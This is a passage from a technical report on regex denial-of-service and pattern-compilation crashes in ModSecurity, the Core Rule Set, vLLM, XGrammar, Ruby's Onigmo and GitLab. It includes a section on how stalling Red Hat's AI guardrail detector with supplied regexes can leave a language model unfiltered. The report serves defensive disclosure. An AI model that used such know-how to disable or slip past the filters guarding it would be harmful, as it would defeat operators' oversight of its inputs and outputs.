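A year later, the Core Rule Set's developers reported a flaw, and Trustwave, the security company that then maintained ModSecurity, denied that it was a flaw.

ModSecurity 2 stopped searching once a rule found a match, but ModSecurity 3 kept going until it had found every match in the text, even if the first was enough to block the request. For some rules, it also saved each match. Even a simple, unambiguous pattern could be slow because the engine ran it tens of thousands of times on a single request.

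Ervin Hegedüs, a CRS developer, reported this to Trustwave on 15 June 2020. OWASP CRS (2020) described a test in which a script with ten parallel connections sent requests of about 700 kilobytes to an eight-core web server. The server stopped responding within seconds but recovered fairly quickly once the requests ended. The project counted 58 vulnerable rules, about a third of those in a default installation, and gave the flaw a score of 7.5. It also complained that ModSecurity 3 had introduced the new behaviour without documenting it.

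Trustwave replied in *ModSecurity Regular Expressions and Disputed CVE-2020-15598*, now on the website of LevelBlue, which has since bought the company. Trustwave agreed that the documentation was lacking but maintained that the engine was doing exactly the work its rules required. It argued that nothing crashed and that the delay was in proportion to the rules, the input and the hardware. One of its researchers had noticed the behaviour three days before the report, and the company had already decided to return to single matches for speed. It saw no reason to rush a security release and suggested that CRS rewrite its rules in the meantime.

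The official record, NVD's *CVE-2020-15598*, includes a further argument from Trustwave, that an attacker would have to know that a site used a suitable rule and roughly what its pattern looked like. This argument is weak for a rule set that anyone can download, and Trustwave wrote in the same reply that publicly visible rule sets such as CRS were more likely to be at risk.

Its point about size was better, since the attack typically needed more than 100 kilobytes of text in a request's arguments, and few sites have to accept that much. But ModSecurity 3 had also dropped a setting from version 2 that limited form submissions separately from file uploads, so operators who accepted large uploads had to write extra rules to get the same effect.

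On 14 September, 91 days after the report, the CRS developers published the flaw along with a patch, which adapted Trustwave's own fix from the development version to the current release. Debian issued a security update, listed as DSA-4765-1 in its entry for CVE-2020-15598, and the web server company NGINX tested the patch and applied it to its commercial firewall module. Both treated the problem as worth fixing at once, though the CVE is still marked as disputed.

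An earlier flaw, CVE-2019-19886, caused no such dispute, perhaps because it is harder to argue that a crash is what the rules specified. While running the CRS tests on both versions of ModSecurity, Hegedüs found that a malformed cookie header crashed version 3. According to Trustwave's account of the discovery, still hosted by LevelBlue, repeated requests could crash the server's worker processes faster than they recovered. OWASP CRS reported a score of 7.5, the same as for the disputed flaw, and a fix in version 3.0.4.

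### Exhaustion without regexes

A firewall has to split a request into its parts before it can apply any rules. Many web applications receive data as JSON, a text format in which objects can contain other objects, and ModSecurity was slow to process very deeply nested JSON. According to the description of CVE-2021-42717 in stack.watch's *OWASP Modsecurity*, a 300-kilobyte request with objects nested tens of thousands deep could occupy one of the web server's few worker processes for minutes and use almost all of the machine's processor time. This attack was more efficient than the disputed one of 2020, which needed ten connections and more than twice as much text in each request.

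Two flaws from 2025 affected a ModSecurity feature called sanitising, which masks passwords and other sensitive values before the firewall logs a request. Rapid7's *CVE-2025-47947* (2025) explains that one form of this action could bring down the service if the request was in JSON. Rapid7's *CVE-2025-48866* describes a similar flaw that let an attacker make the firewall add an excessive number of arguments to its list of values to mask. Only sites with a rule that used the affected action were vulnerable, and operators could avoid the second flaw by removing such rules.

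| Flaw in ModSecurity | Cause | Fixed versions |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2021-42717 | Deeply nested JSON | Later than 3.0.5 and 2.9.4 |
| CVE-2023-28882 | Some inputs crash a worker process in some configurations | 3.0.9 |
| CVE-2023-38285 | An inefficient algorithm | 3.0.10 |
| CVE-2025-47947 | Masking of matched values in JSON requests | 2.9.9 |
| CVE-2025-48866 | Too many arguments to mask | 2.9.10 |

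All five have a score of 7.5, although only some require a particular rule or configuration. The scoring formula gives that number to any flaw that an attacker can exploit easily over the network without logging in, if it takes the service down completely and does nothing else. Evasion can score higher. Stack.watch lists two flaws, fixed by ModSecurity in November 2026, that let content past the firewall without slowing it, and both scored 8.6.

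The GCVE (2025) record for CVE-2025-48866 also contains an automated forecast of how likely attackers are to exploit the flaw within 30 days. The forecast was 0.8% in October 2026.

Counts of such flaws can be too low or too high. Stack.watch lists only one ModSecurity vulnerability for 2025, but there were at least three. Besides the two in the table, version 2.9.11 fixed CVE-2025-52891, a crash caused by an empty element in XML data, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *github owasp-modsecurity/ModSecurity v2.9.11*. Stack.watch also lists CVE-2024-46292, a supposed memory error that ModSecurity's developers could not reproduce and said would require a size limit far above what the documentation supports.

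Two more crashes became known in April 2026. ModSecurity's *About CVE-2026-30923 and 2026-42268* (2026) traces the first to the code that decodes hexadecimal text, which represents each byte as two digits or letters. If a site had a rule that used this decoding, one crafted request could overflow a value in memory and crash the server process. Two teams reported it separately, one from Poland's national incident response centre.

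The second crash was in three functions that recognize official identity numbers, including US social security numbers. A calculation could go below zero in a variable that cannot hold negative numbers. Operators use these functions to keep personal data from leaking, so the sites at risk were probably the more careful ones. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-42268* recommends removing rules that use the functions if an update isn't possible. Fluid Attacks' *Out-of-bounds read In modsecurity* lists Debian's repaired package as 3.0.15-1. CIRCL's *OWASP ModSecurity* (2026) lists an update for openSUSE Linux on 11 May, 13 days after the advisories.

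### Twelve rules with one mistake

In July 2026 the Core Rule Set had another ReDoS flaw, this time in rules that detect attempts to run commands on a Unix server. The developers build long patterns from shared fragments, and one fragment used in 12 rules contained a loop that could match a run of spaces in more than one way. *CRS versions 4.28.0, 4.25.1 LTS and 3.3.10 released* (2026) lists the flaw as high severity, with the exact score still pending.

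The match limit, the "safety belt" of 2019, was back in ModSecurity 3 by then, and it stopped the runaway match. But when the regex engine hits the limit, it returns an error, which ModSecurity treats as no match. A single request from someone who hasn't logged in could therefore waste processor time and also get a harmful command past the rule that should have caught it.

With a lower limit, the engine stops sooner and each request takes less computation, but the command still goes uninspected. Smaller limits on request size make the attack harder without preventing it, and switching off the 12 rules removes the protection. The project found no workaround on ModSecurity that kept detection fully intact, and advised everyone to install one of the three new versions. Two of them, 4.28.0 and 4.25.1, also fix several other ambiguous patterns.

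Sites that run the same rules on Coraza, another open-source firewall engine, did not need to fix this flaw because Coraza matches patterns with RE2, a linear-time regular expression engine.

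## Do moderation tools and AI guardrails have the same weakness?

AI guardrails can have the same weakness as web application firewalls. In July 2026, the same month the Core Rule Set's developers repaired their twelve rules, Red Hat disclosed a ReDoS flaw in a guardrail for language models. This flaw was worse because the guardrail also accepted patterns from whoever sent it a text to check, so an attacker could supply a slow pattern instead of having to find one among those written by the developers, as with the Core Rule Set.

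Regex filters come in two designs. With operator-written patterns, the operator or a vendor writes the regexes and untrusted users supply only the text. With user-supplied patterns, those users supply the regexes too.

### A list of patterns in every request

Red Hat OpenShift AI is a commercial platform on which companies run their own AI models. Its guardrails-detectors component includes a regex detector for personal data. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with Guardrails* lists seven ready-made patterns, for data such as email addresses, credit card numbers and UK postcodes, and an option to use a custom regex instead. The project's PyPI page, *guardrails-detectors*, also mentions custom regexes, so the feature that caused the problem was deliberate.

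A request to the detector contains the text to check and a list of patterns to apply. Red Hat's *Bug 2498188 (CVE-2026-15154)* (2026) explains that the code treated any entry on the list that wasn't the name of a ready-made pattern as a regex and passed it unchanged to Python's standard engine, which backtracks and has no time limit. The detector itself didn't limit the matching time, the complexity or length of the pattern, or the length of the text.

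Using one list for both names and patterns also meant that if a developer misspelled "email", the detector would have searched for the misspelled word and ignored every email address, without reporting an error.

### Four workers, four requests

The detector ran as four workers, copies of a program that share incoming requests. One hostile request kept a worker's processor fully busy until the match ended. Red Hat describes this as indefinite, and since a match whose running time grows exponentially can take months, in practice someone has to kill the worker.

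Four such requests at once occupied the whole detector. If an operator restarted it, the attacker could send four more. Running extra copies of the detector would make the attack only slightly harder, since the attacker would need just forty requests to occupy ten copies with four workers each.

The damage could spread because other programs wait for the detector's result. In Red Hat's product, a program called the Guardrails Orchestrator sends texts to the detectors and collects their results. It can check both a language model's input and its output, according to Red Hat's *Configuring the Guardrails Orchestrator service*. The attack either stops the whole guarded service or leaves the language model without that filter, depending on how the operator has configured the orchestrator to handle a missing detector.

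### Why the score is only 6.5

CVE-2026-15154 has a CVSS score of 6.5, which is "medium". Red Hat's *CVE-2026-15154* rates the attack as easy, with no login or action by a victim required, and the loss of availability as high. But Red Hat set the attack vector to "adjacent network", meaning the attacker must already be on the same local network as the detector or in a similarly restricted zone. With the other ratings unchanged, an attack that could come from anywhere on the internet would score 7.5, the same as the ModSecurity flaws.

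The restriction reflects confirmation from the project's maintainer, Rob Geada, that end users don't call the detector directly. Their requests normally pass through the orchestrator or another application, so a member of the public chatting with a company's assistant would have no obvious way to send the detector a pattern.

How much protection this gives depends on who chooses the patterns at the orchestrator. Red Hat's *Using FMS Guardrails for AI safety* shows two designs. In one, an administrator registers a check for email addresses, social security numbers and credit card numbers, and later requests contain only the check's name and the user's messages. In the other, each request to the orchestrator names the patterns to apply. That example also turns on authentication, which limits who can call the orchestrator. But an application that let its users fill in the pattern field could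 pass on a hostile regex, and the orchestrator would then be a weaker barrier than the score implies.

The score also leaves out the possible bypass. Red Hat mentions a "bypass of guardrail protections" in its statement, yet the ratings for confidentiality and integrity are both "none". This is defensible, because the bypass happens only if the orchestrator lets traffic through when a detector is down. But under the CVSS formula, even a "low" integrity rating would have raised the score to 7.1, which is "high". A company that relies on the filter to keep customers' card numbers away from a model may care more about the bypass than about the outage.

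### An AI audit and a fix in August

Red Hat found the flaw in an internal audit under Project Glasswing, a programme in which Anthropic gave selected organisations its Claude Mythos Preview model to help secure their software. The discovery suggests that nobody had looked closely at this code before, but it is weak evidence of the model's skill. Only a few lines of code separate the request field from the regex engine, so a human reviewer who followed that field would probably have noticed the problem.

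Developers had added the code fairly recently, while moving the built-in detectors to Python, and it had never been in one of the open-source project's numbered releases. Red Hat's customers got it because Red Hat builds its product from the project's development version. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-15154* (2026), therefore identifies the vulnerable open-source code by a point in its change history, and a security scanner that compares only release numbers could miss it.

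Red Hat received the report on 26 June 2026 and published the flaw on 8 July. An earlier version of Red Hat's *CVE-2026-15154* (2026) listed the fix as deferred. Red Hat released fixed versions of OpenShift AI on 11 August, 46 days after the report. Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:53261* (2026) announced version 2.25.10, *RHSA-2026:53263* (2026) announced version 3.3.6, and *RHSA-2026:53262* (2026) covered the 3.4 series. The official record lists three later updates.

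The notices for 2.25.10 and 3.3.6 carry the label "critical", but each covers 18 vulnerabilities. Red Hat rates this one as moderate.

For the 34 days between disclosure and repair, anyone could read a working example of the attack in Red Hat's public bug tracker. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-15154* (2026), a tracker entry with data from 21 November, reports no known exploitation and no listing in the KEV catalog, and gives a 0.4% chance of exploitation within 30 days. OffSeq also found no exploit code in two public collections, but that offers little reassurance because the bug report already contains a working request.

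### Patterns from the developers, text from strangers

There are few confirmed ReDoS advisories for AI guardrails. GCVE's *Inefficient Regular Expression Complexity* lists about 900 published vulnerabilities of this kind, including several in AI software, but the ones most similar to Red Hat's case are in web filters, testing tools, agent frameworks and language libraries. The small number of guardrail advisories may reflect how recently people began auditing guardrails as much as how safe they are.

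One of these related tools is fastapi-guard, a security library for websites built with the Python framework FastAPI. It checks incoming requests for signs of an attack using patterns its developers wrote. Some patterns took polynomial time, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-53539* (2025) warns that a single request of a few kilobytes could make a service unresponsive for hours. For a delay that long, the running time must have grown faster than quadratically. With cubic growth, 8,000 characters would take about 85 minutes at 100 million attempts a second.

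The inspection that made sites vulnerable was on by default, and a worker busy with one request couldn't serve any others, according to GCVE's *GHSA-j47q-rc62-w448* (2025). OSV's *CVE-2025-53539* (2025) lists a severity score of 6.9 for the vulnerability.

The repair created another flaw. To reduce backtracking, the developers limited the length of the strings the pattern could match, so it missed attacks longer than the limit. The advisory for this second flaw, GitLab's *CVE-2025-54365* (2025), appeared 16 days after the first. The Core Rule Set's developers said a rewrite in 2019 took them two months because it was hard to make the patterns faster without missing attacks.

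Giskard, a framework for testing AI systems, had a similar problem with its own patterns. Certain text in a dataset could make one of its built-in checks take exponential time. GitHub's security researchers found the flaw, CVE-2024-52524, and version 2.15.5 fixed it. The description reproduced by GCVE calls it "Remote Code Execution", which would let an attacker run programs on the machine, but the rest of the entry describes only slow matching. Giskard runs before an AI system goes into service, so a stall delays the testers without cutting off the public.

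Other filter makers have taken precautions without waiting for an advisory. Microsoft's Presidio finds personal data in text, and Snyk's *presidio-analyzer* lists no known security issues for it. In March 2026 its developers prepared a change, visible on GitHub (2026), that stops a regex after 60 seconds unless the operator sets another limit. This prevents a stall lasting days, but on a service with four workers, an attacker who found a slow enough pattern could still keep all of them busy with about four requests a minute.

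LLM gateways, through which companies route their requests to language models, often include regex filters too. agentgateway's *Regex filters* describes custom patterns and ready-made detectors for personal data, which can block a prompt or mask part of a reply. MuleSoft's gateway has a similar list of forbidden patterns and matches them with a linear-time engine to avoid the risk from backtracking, so attackers can't use a customer's ambiguous pattern to stall the gateway.

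### Who counts as a user?

Advisories often attribute ReDoS flaws to a "user-supplied" pattern, but the user may be a stranger on the internet or the programmer who installed the software. In 2026 Giskard had another ReDoS flaw, CVE-2026-40319, with almost the same coding mistake as Red Hat's. A check in its giskard-checks package passed a pattern straight to Python's regex engine without a time limit. GCVE's *GHSA-RQ2Q-4R55-9877* (2026) explains that giskard-checks is a testing library that developers run locally, defining the checks in their own code or configuration.

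An attacker would need permission to change a check to exploit the flaw, and would then have to wait for someone to run the tests, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-40319* (2026). Anyone with that much access to a company's code can probably do worse things than slow down its tests. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2489* (2026) lists CVSS scores of 1.0 under version 4 and 5.5 under version 3.

PraisonAI, a framework for building AI agents, was more exposed. It let callers search an index of the agent's tools and treated their search terms as regexes. In the test that GCVE reproduces, one search over two texts of about thirty characters took 376 seconds. Each additional character doubles the work, so with ten more the search would have taken over four days. The server also required no access key by default, so anyone who could reach it over the network could send the search. The vulnerability's severity score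 is nevertheless 6.5, which is based on an attacker with basic privileges, and it would be 7.5 if no privileges were needed.

The research assistant gpt_academic let users choose source files with a regex, and that regex could hang its server. The language toolkit NLTK had two functions that ran patterns from their callers without a time limit. GCVE lists one of these flaws, CVE-2026-80205, with a severity score of 7.5. Neither tool is a safety filter, but a developer could make the same mistake in one.

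| Flaw | Software | Who supplies the pattern | CVSS 3 | CVSS 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-15154 | guardrails-detectors | Sender of the request | 6.5 | – |
| CVE-2025-53539 | fastapi-guard | The library's developers | – | 6.9 |
| CVE-2024-52524 | Giskard | The framework's developers | – | 6.9 |
| CVE-2026-40319 | giskard-checks | Programmer who writes the tests | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| CVE-2026-34939 | PraisonAI | Sender of the search | 6.5 | – |
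| CVE-2024-12391 | gpt_academic | User of the assistant | 6.5 | – |
| CVE-2026-80205 | NLTK | Caller of the function | 7.5 | 8.7 |

NLTK and giskard-checks are both libraries that run any pattern they receive, but NLTK has a CVSS 4 score of 8.7 and giskard-checks has a score of 1.0. The analysts who scored NLTK assumed that an application would pass it patterns from the internet, while those who scored giskard-checks assumed that the patterns would stay in the developer's own files. A company that uses either library has to check which assumption fits its software.

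### Why strangers' patterns are worse

When operators write the patterns, they have a finite list that they can analyse for ambiguity. They can also test each pattern on awkward text and rewrite the slow ones, as the Core Rule Set's developers did. If users supply the patterns, operators can't review them until the request arrives. The service could try to reject ambiguous patterns automatically, but Liu and colleagues found that detectors that count only paths can miss patterns made slow by a backreference.

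Limits on text length also become much less useful when an attacker supplies the pattern, because the attacker can always choose one that takes exponential time to match, and no chat service could set its limit low enough to stop that.

A regex can also crash software before any matching starts. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-48943* (2025) describes how an invalid regex crashed vLLM, a program for running language models.

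Operator-written patterns can still be more dangerous in practice, because a filter has to accept text from everybody, while usually far fewer people can submit a pattern. Anyone who could send a web request to a site using fastapi-guard could attack it, but an attacker needed internal network access to reach Red Hat's detector. User-supplied patterns are more dangerous when the same people can reach both filters.

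Custom regexes are also easier to do without. Most applications that screen for personal data need a few standard patterns, and if a detector accepts only the names of those patterns, an outsider cannot supply a regex. This restriction is a problem for customers with unusual needs, such as a hospital that wants to detect its own patient numbers. An administrator could register such a pattern in advance, as in Red Hat's example with the named check.

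### Forums, chats and wikis

In community moderation, it also matters who writes the patterns. On a self-hosted forum, the owner or a few trusted moderators might maintain a regex list of banned words. Members supply only the posts, so the main risks are a careless pattern and a member who discovers it. A wiki that checks every edit against rules from trusted editors has the same risks.

A platform that hosts thousands of communities may be closer to Red Hat's case if it lets anyone open a chat group and write regexes for the group's automatic moderator. Members see the group's owner as an operator, but the platform doesn't know them. The owner could write a slow pattern and then post a message that triggers it, or could cause the same problem by accident with a pattern that is slow on ordinary conversation. An email provider that lets customers write spam rules as regexes takes the same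 risk.

These are inferences from how such filters work, not reports of attacks on them. If a platform runs each group's patterns in a separate process with its own share of processor time, a slow pattern holds up only that group's messages. If all the groups share the same few workers, one group's slow pattern can stop moderation for everyone.

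## Can a rule or pattern crash the filter that loads it?

Yes, an engine has to compile a pattern before it can match anything, and during that step a pattern can crash the engine, use up its memory or corrupt it. The filter then fails before it inspects any messages. In October 2026 attackers tried to use a bug of this kind in Ruby's regex engine to take over servers, which is much worse than stalling them.

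### From written pattern to internal program

Most engines do three things to compile a pattern, though they divide the work differently. They parse the pattern, reading it character by character to work out its structure. Parsing `gr(a|e)y` produces a small tree with four parts in sequence, the third being a choice between two letters. They build the internal program, a list of instructions such as "match a g" or "try either of these branches". They reserve memory for the program, either all at once or as it grows.

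An unhandled error is the simplest failure. A pattern with an opening parenthesis but no closing one is invalid, so the engine stops and reports an error. That is correct behaviour, but if the program that called the engine doesn't handle the error, it may crash.

Runaway recursion usually comes from nesting. A parser typically handles a pair of parentheses by calling itself on the contents, and each unfinished call uses memory in an area called the stack. If the stack holds 8 megabytes and each call uses 200 bytes, about 40,000 unfinished calls fill it, and the operating system ends the program. A definition that refers to itself can cause the same crash with very little text.

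Memory can also run out when a short pattern has a huge internal program.

Memory corruption is the most dangerous failure. In languages such as C, programmers manage memory by hand, and a mistake can make an engine write outside the space it has reserved. One such mistake is an integer overflow. Suppose an engine stores the size of its internal program in a 32-bit number, which restarts from zero after 4,294,967,295. If the program needs 4,294,967,396 bytes, the stored size is 100. The engine reserves 100 bytes and writes its instructions far past the end of them, over whatever data is there. Usually the software crashes, but an attacker who can influence what gets overwritten may be able to make it run their own code.

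Memory-safe languages such as Go and Rust prevent most corruption of this kind, but an engine written in one of them can still run out of stack or memory.

### Counts inside counts

A number in braces repeats the element before it, so `a{3}` means the same as `aaa`. A backtracking engine can track the repetitions with a counter. Thompson's automaton has no counter because it stores only its current state, so an engine that uses his method normally makes a separate copy of the element for each repetition.

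Nested repeat counts multiply the number of copies. If a group repeated 1,000 times contains an element repeated 1,000 times, the engine writes out that element a million times. The table assumes that each copy takes one 8-byte instruction.

| Nested counts of 1,000 | Length of the pattern | Copies | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 characters | 1,000 | 8 kilobytes |
| 2 | 15 characters | 1 million | 8 megabytes |
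| 3 | 23 characters | 1 billion | 8 gigabytes |
| 4 | 31 characters | 1 trillion | 8 terabytes |

A pattern with k nested counts of m produces m^k copies, but each level adds only a few characters. Limiting pattern length therefore gives little protection, since 100 characters can hold twelve levels. Limiting each count isn't enough either. With a maximum count of 10, a 100-character pattern can still hold 16 levels, which produce 10 quadrillion copies. Well-designed engines cap the product of the nested counts, or the size of the compiled program, and reject patterns that exceed the cap.

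That cap has to be well below what would fit in memory, because a linear-time engine also slows down as the compiled pattern grows. A pattern with two nested counts of 1,000 needs only 8 megabytes, but matching it against a 10,000-character message can take up to 10 billion steps, or 100 seconds at 100 million steps a second.

### An invalid regex stops a model server

vLLM, the program for running language models that an invalid regex could crash, compiles patterns for a feature called structured output. A client can require the model's reply to fit a regex or a JSON schema, which is a description of the fields that a piece of JSON data must contain. A shop that sorts reviews into "positive" and "negative" can rule out every other answer this way. The client's description goes into a compiler on the same server that runs the model.

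MITRE's *vLLM allows clients to crash the openai server with invalid regex* (2025), the official record of CVE-2025-48943, lists every version from 0.8.0 until 0.9.0, which fixed the flaw, as vulnerable. Its severity score is 6.5 because an attacker needs at least basic access to the server. CVE-2025-48942 is the same flaw triggered by an invalid JSON schema instead of a regex, and OSV's *PYSEC-2025-54* (2025) lists the same vulnerable versions.

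Both crashes happened because vLLM mishandled an error. In its automatic setting, vLLM first used a library called XGrammar to check the client's description. If XGrammar rejected it, vLLM treated the description as valid but dependent on a feature XGrammar didn't support, and passed it to a second library, guidance, without another check. Jason-CKY (2025), the contributor who wrote the repair, explained that an invalid regex, schema or formal grammar could crash the server this way. With the repair, guidance also checks the description before anything compiles it.

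The contributor proposed this change publicly on 4 May 2025, with a description of the crash, and vLLM's developers merged it on 12 May. OSV's *vLLM allows clients to crash the openai server with invalid regex* (2025) reproduces the security advisory, which came out on 28 May. Anyone following the project could have learned of the crash up to 24 days before operators who rely on advisories.

The official description also labels the regex flaw "ReDoS", and NVD's *CVE-2025-48943 Detail* repeats the label. This is misleading because the flaw, as described, doesn't involve slow matching. MITRE's record classifies it as an uncaught exception, meaning an error that no code handles. An operator who trusted the label might set a time limit on matching, which would not prevent the crash.

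vLLM isn't a guardrail, but an operator can run a guardrail model on it. If clients can send their own schemas to the same server, one client's invalid schema takes the guardrail down along with everything else there. A guardrail on its own server, with output formats that only the operator writes, would not have this problem.

### Four more ways to overload a compiler

XGrammar, the library that correctly rejected those invalid patterns, has also had flaws. It compiles grammars, which are sets of rules that describe a format and can express nested structures that a regex can't.

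The hardest of these flaws to notice was in XGrammar's cache, which kept every compiled grammar in memory for reuse and had no size limit. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Xgrammar package* explains that many small requests, each with a different JSON schema, would eventually fill the machine's memory. No single request looks suspicious, so limiting the size of each grammar doesn't help. If a compiled grammar took 100 kilobytes, a million of them would take 100 gigabytes.

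CVE-2025-57809 is a flaw in XGrammar: a grammar that refers to itself in certain ways could cause endless recursion and crash it. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-57809* gives the flaw a score of 7.5 and rates it "important" because one grammar reliably stops a service, with no login required. That rating depends on strangers being able to submit grammars, which they often can. GitLab's *CVE-2025-57809* (2025) notes that several tools accept grammars from users and pass them to XGrammar. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-57809 xgrammar* (2025) lists all versions before 0.1.21 as vulnerable.

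Two versions later, XGrammar 0.1.23 introduced an optimizer that was meant to make it faster but processed grammars of more than 100,000 characters very slowly, according to OSV's *xgrammar vulnerable to denial of service by huge enum grammar* (2025). GitLab's *CVE-2025-58446* (2025) reports that a grammar that would fit in most models' context windows, the amount of text they can take in at once, took minutes to process. Version 0.1.16 had handled the same test without trouble. The effect resembles that of ReDoS, but the delay comes before the model has written anything to match. Version 0.1.24 fixed the flaw.

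The latest of the four, CVE-2026-25048, is a crash triggered by deeply nested syntax. OSV's *xgrammar* (2026) lists it as published on 5 March 2026 and fixed in version 0.1.32. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-25048* reports no workaround that met the company's standards, so operators had to update or stop accepting external grammars.

All four flaws appeared in one library within about a year. The library is young and suddenly had to read input from strangers, which probably explains the flaws more than carelessness does. Ruby's regex engine is far older and had worse flaws.

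### Ruby's engine and GitLab's servers

Companies use GitLab to store source code and run automated jobs that build and test it. Users can include regexes in the settings for these jobs, and GitLab compiles them with Onigmo, Ruby's built-in regex engine. Ruby's *Regexp compilation fixes* (2026) explains that crafted patterns could corrupt memory while Onigmo compiled them. GitLab found that an attacker could use this flaw to run code on its servers.

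Researcher Johan Carlsson reported all four flaws within a month, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026).

| GitLab's CVE | Bug in Ruby's engine | Score | Login needed | GitLab's fix | First fixed version of Ruby 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-89078 | Double free after a failed parse | 9.9 | Yes | 23 September | 4.0.0 |
| CVE-2026-93577 | Overflow in the size of a compiled pattern | 9.9 | Yes | 23 September | 4.0.8 |
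| CVE-2026-97229 | The same overflow | 10.0 | No | 12 October | 4.0.8 |
| CVE-2026-110264 | Overflow of internal IDs in patterns with many repeats | 10.0 | No | 21 October | 4.0.9 |

In a double free, a program releases the same piece of memory twice. The system may then assign that piece to two parts of the program at once, and each overwrites the other's data.

The Ruby project traces CVE-2026-93577 and CVE-2026-97229 to the same bug, so GitLab's September fix, released in version 19.4.1 and for two older series, seems to have left another way to trigger the same overflow, this time without a login. GitLab released the October fix in versions 19.4.2, 19.3.5 and 19.2.8. Nine days later, administrators who had installed it had to update again for CVE-2026-110264.

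The first three flaws affected GitLab only from version 19.2 on. CVE-2026-110264 went back to version 7.0, released in 2014, and GitLab issued seven fixed versions at once, four of them for series it normally no longer repairs. The company offered no workaround and didn't disclose the conditions under which an attacker could exploit this flaw, so administrators couldn't tell from their settings whether they were safe.

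Ruby's 4.0 series has included the fix for the double free since its first release, but the older 3.3 and 3.4 series got it only on 23 October 2026, in versions 3.3.13 and 3.4.12. Ruby's developers evidently didn't consider the fix urgent for users of the older series. Versions 3.3.13, 3.4.12 and 4.0.9 fix all four CVEs.

Around the same time, developers fixed a similar flaw in PCRE2, another widely used regex library. OpenNET's *Уязвимость в GitLab, допускающая удалённое выполнение кода* (2026), a Russian news report on the GitLab flaw, mentions the PCRE2 flaw in passing and says an integer overflow did not cause it.

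### What happened at Alpine Linux

The best public account of an attack is *GitLab security incident* (2026) by Alpine Linux, a project that makes a small version of the Linux operating system and runs its own GitLab server. The report describes how two reasonable-looking updates left the server open to attack.

GitLab released its fix for CVE-2026-97229 on 12 October. The team updated the next day but mistakenly installed version 19.3.4 instead of 19.3.5, an easy mistake because OpenNET's report had also named 19.3.4 as a fixed version. On the same day, the security company Rapid7 published a working exploit, according to CrowdSec's *GitLab Server Takeover (CVE-2026-97229)* (2026).

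A week later, someone registered a new account on Alpine's server and began sending crafted settings, which crashed GitLab's worker processes eight times. In four of the crashes, the exploit got partway through before failing. The attacker had also downloaded Alpine's own build of GitLab, which the team took as a sign that they were adjusting the exploit to that server.

On 22 October the team updated to 19.3.6, which included GitLab's fix, but the server remained as vulnerable as before. The fix patched the copy of Ruby inside GitLab's official packages, whereas Alpine's build used standard Ruby. The team did not notice until 26 October. Ruby's own fix for the series Alpine used had come out on 23 October, ten days after the exploit became public.

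Alpine found no evidence that the attacker's code ran, but could not rule it out. A successful exploit would not have caused a crash or appeared in the web logs, some other logs from that day were gone, and nobody had recorded outgoing connections. The team rebuilt the server from scratch, reset every password and replaced GitLab's secret keys. It also compared recent changes to its software with a developer's copy and the records of 45 build machines, and found no tampering. The keys that sign Alpine's packages had never been on the server.

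The crashes were therefore signs of an attack that might have gone unnoticed had it worked. GitLab has since published a rule for detecting crashes in Onigmo, according to The Hacker News. If a filter compiles patterns from outside, an unexplained crash in its regex engine is a reason for the operator to investigate as well as restart it.

CISA added CVE-2026-97229 to its KEV catalog on 29 October. The Japanese news report *米当局、Ciscoセキュリティ製品と「GitLab」の脆弱性悪用に警鐘* (Security NEXT, 2026) says that CISA traced the flaw to Onigmo and warned that other products could be affected. According to Lee (2026) in *Weekly Security Brief*, federal agencies had until 1 November to act. The catalog entry confirms that attackers tried to exploit the flaw, but not that any succeeded, because CISA also counts failed attempts.

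CrowdSec, which sells protection against such attacks, saw 102 internet addresses send matching requests between 4 and 9 November. The median address had probed for 129 vulnerabilities. That looks like broad automated scanning, and most of it was probably unrelated to the person who targeted Alpine.

### Why a time limit doesn't help

Ruby lets programmers set a time limit on matching, and its documentation recommends one for patterns from untrusted sources. The limit works against catastrophic backtracking, but according to Ruby's announcement, it doesn't protect against these four flaws. The damage happens during compilation, before matching starts. ModSecurity's match limit wouldn't help either, because it counts the work done during matching.

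Starting the timer earlier would catch a slow compilation like XGrammar's, but it would not stop memory corruption, which can take far less than a second. The attacker's code might already be running when the time ran out. Limiting patterns to short ones would not solve the problem either, since Ruby's developers warn that short patterns can trigger some of the bugs. Updating fixes the bugs, and Ruby's developers advise anyone who can't update to stop compiling patterns from untrusted input. Running the compiler in an isolated process limits the damage but has drawbacks.

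### Is the pattern or the engine at fault?

GitLab attributes CVE-2026-97229 to "insufficient regular expression validation" in a description that Intruder's *CVE-2026-97229* (2026) reproduces, which implies that GitLab should have rejected the pattern before passing it to the engine. GitLab did check patterns first, according to CrowdSec, but the overflow happened afterwards, inside Onigmo. Such a check can only exclude dangers that its author knows about.

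Ruby's developers have generally considered it unsafe to compile patterns from untrusted input, and they did not request CVE identifiers of their own for the four repairs. But they have twice treated similar bugs as vulnerabilities in Ruby, in 2022 and 2024. They also concede that Ruby's documentation discusses untrusted patterns only as a cause of denial of service and doesn't make clear whether compiling them is supported. A programmer who read it and set the recommended time limit could reasonably have believed that no other protection was needed.

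A moderation tool written in Ruby that compiles its users' patterns has the same bugs until someone updates Ruby. But the CVEs name GitLab as the vulnerable product, so a security scanner that searches for known flaws in Ruby may miss the bugs. The Ruby project advises users to track the fixes under GitLab's identifiers, which the developer of a chat filter would have little reason to look up.

These attacks don't threaten a filter whose patterns all come from its own developers. The danger is greatest for services like the chat platform that lets any group's owner write moderation rules. An attacker who can run code inside such a filter can read every message it checks and change its verdicts, in every group it serves. Red Hat's detector also accepted patterns from strangers, but it used Python's engine, so its known flaw could only make it stall.

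### When the pattern is stored

The invalid regex that crashed vLLM arrived in a request, so restarting the server worked until the next such request. A filter that loads a crashing pattern from a rule file is harder to recover, because it reloads the pattern and crashes every time it starts, until someone removes the rule by hand or the filter is able to start without it.

A rule can crash the filter that loads it without any attacker being involved. After Cloudflare deployed a slow firewall rule in 2019, its engineers could still switch the firewall off remotely, but a rule that crashed each machine at startup could have removed that option. Such a rule is easy to catch before deployment because it crashes the first machine that loads it, whatever the traffic. A slow pattern is harder to catch because it may pass every test until it meets text that triggers the slowdown.

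## Can an attacker change the filter's own rules?

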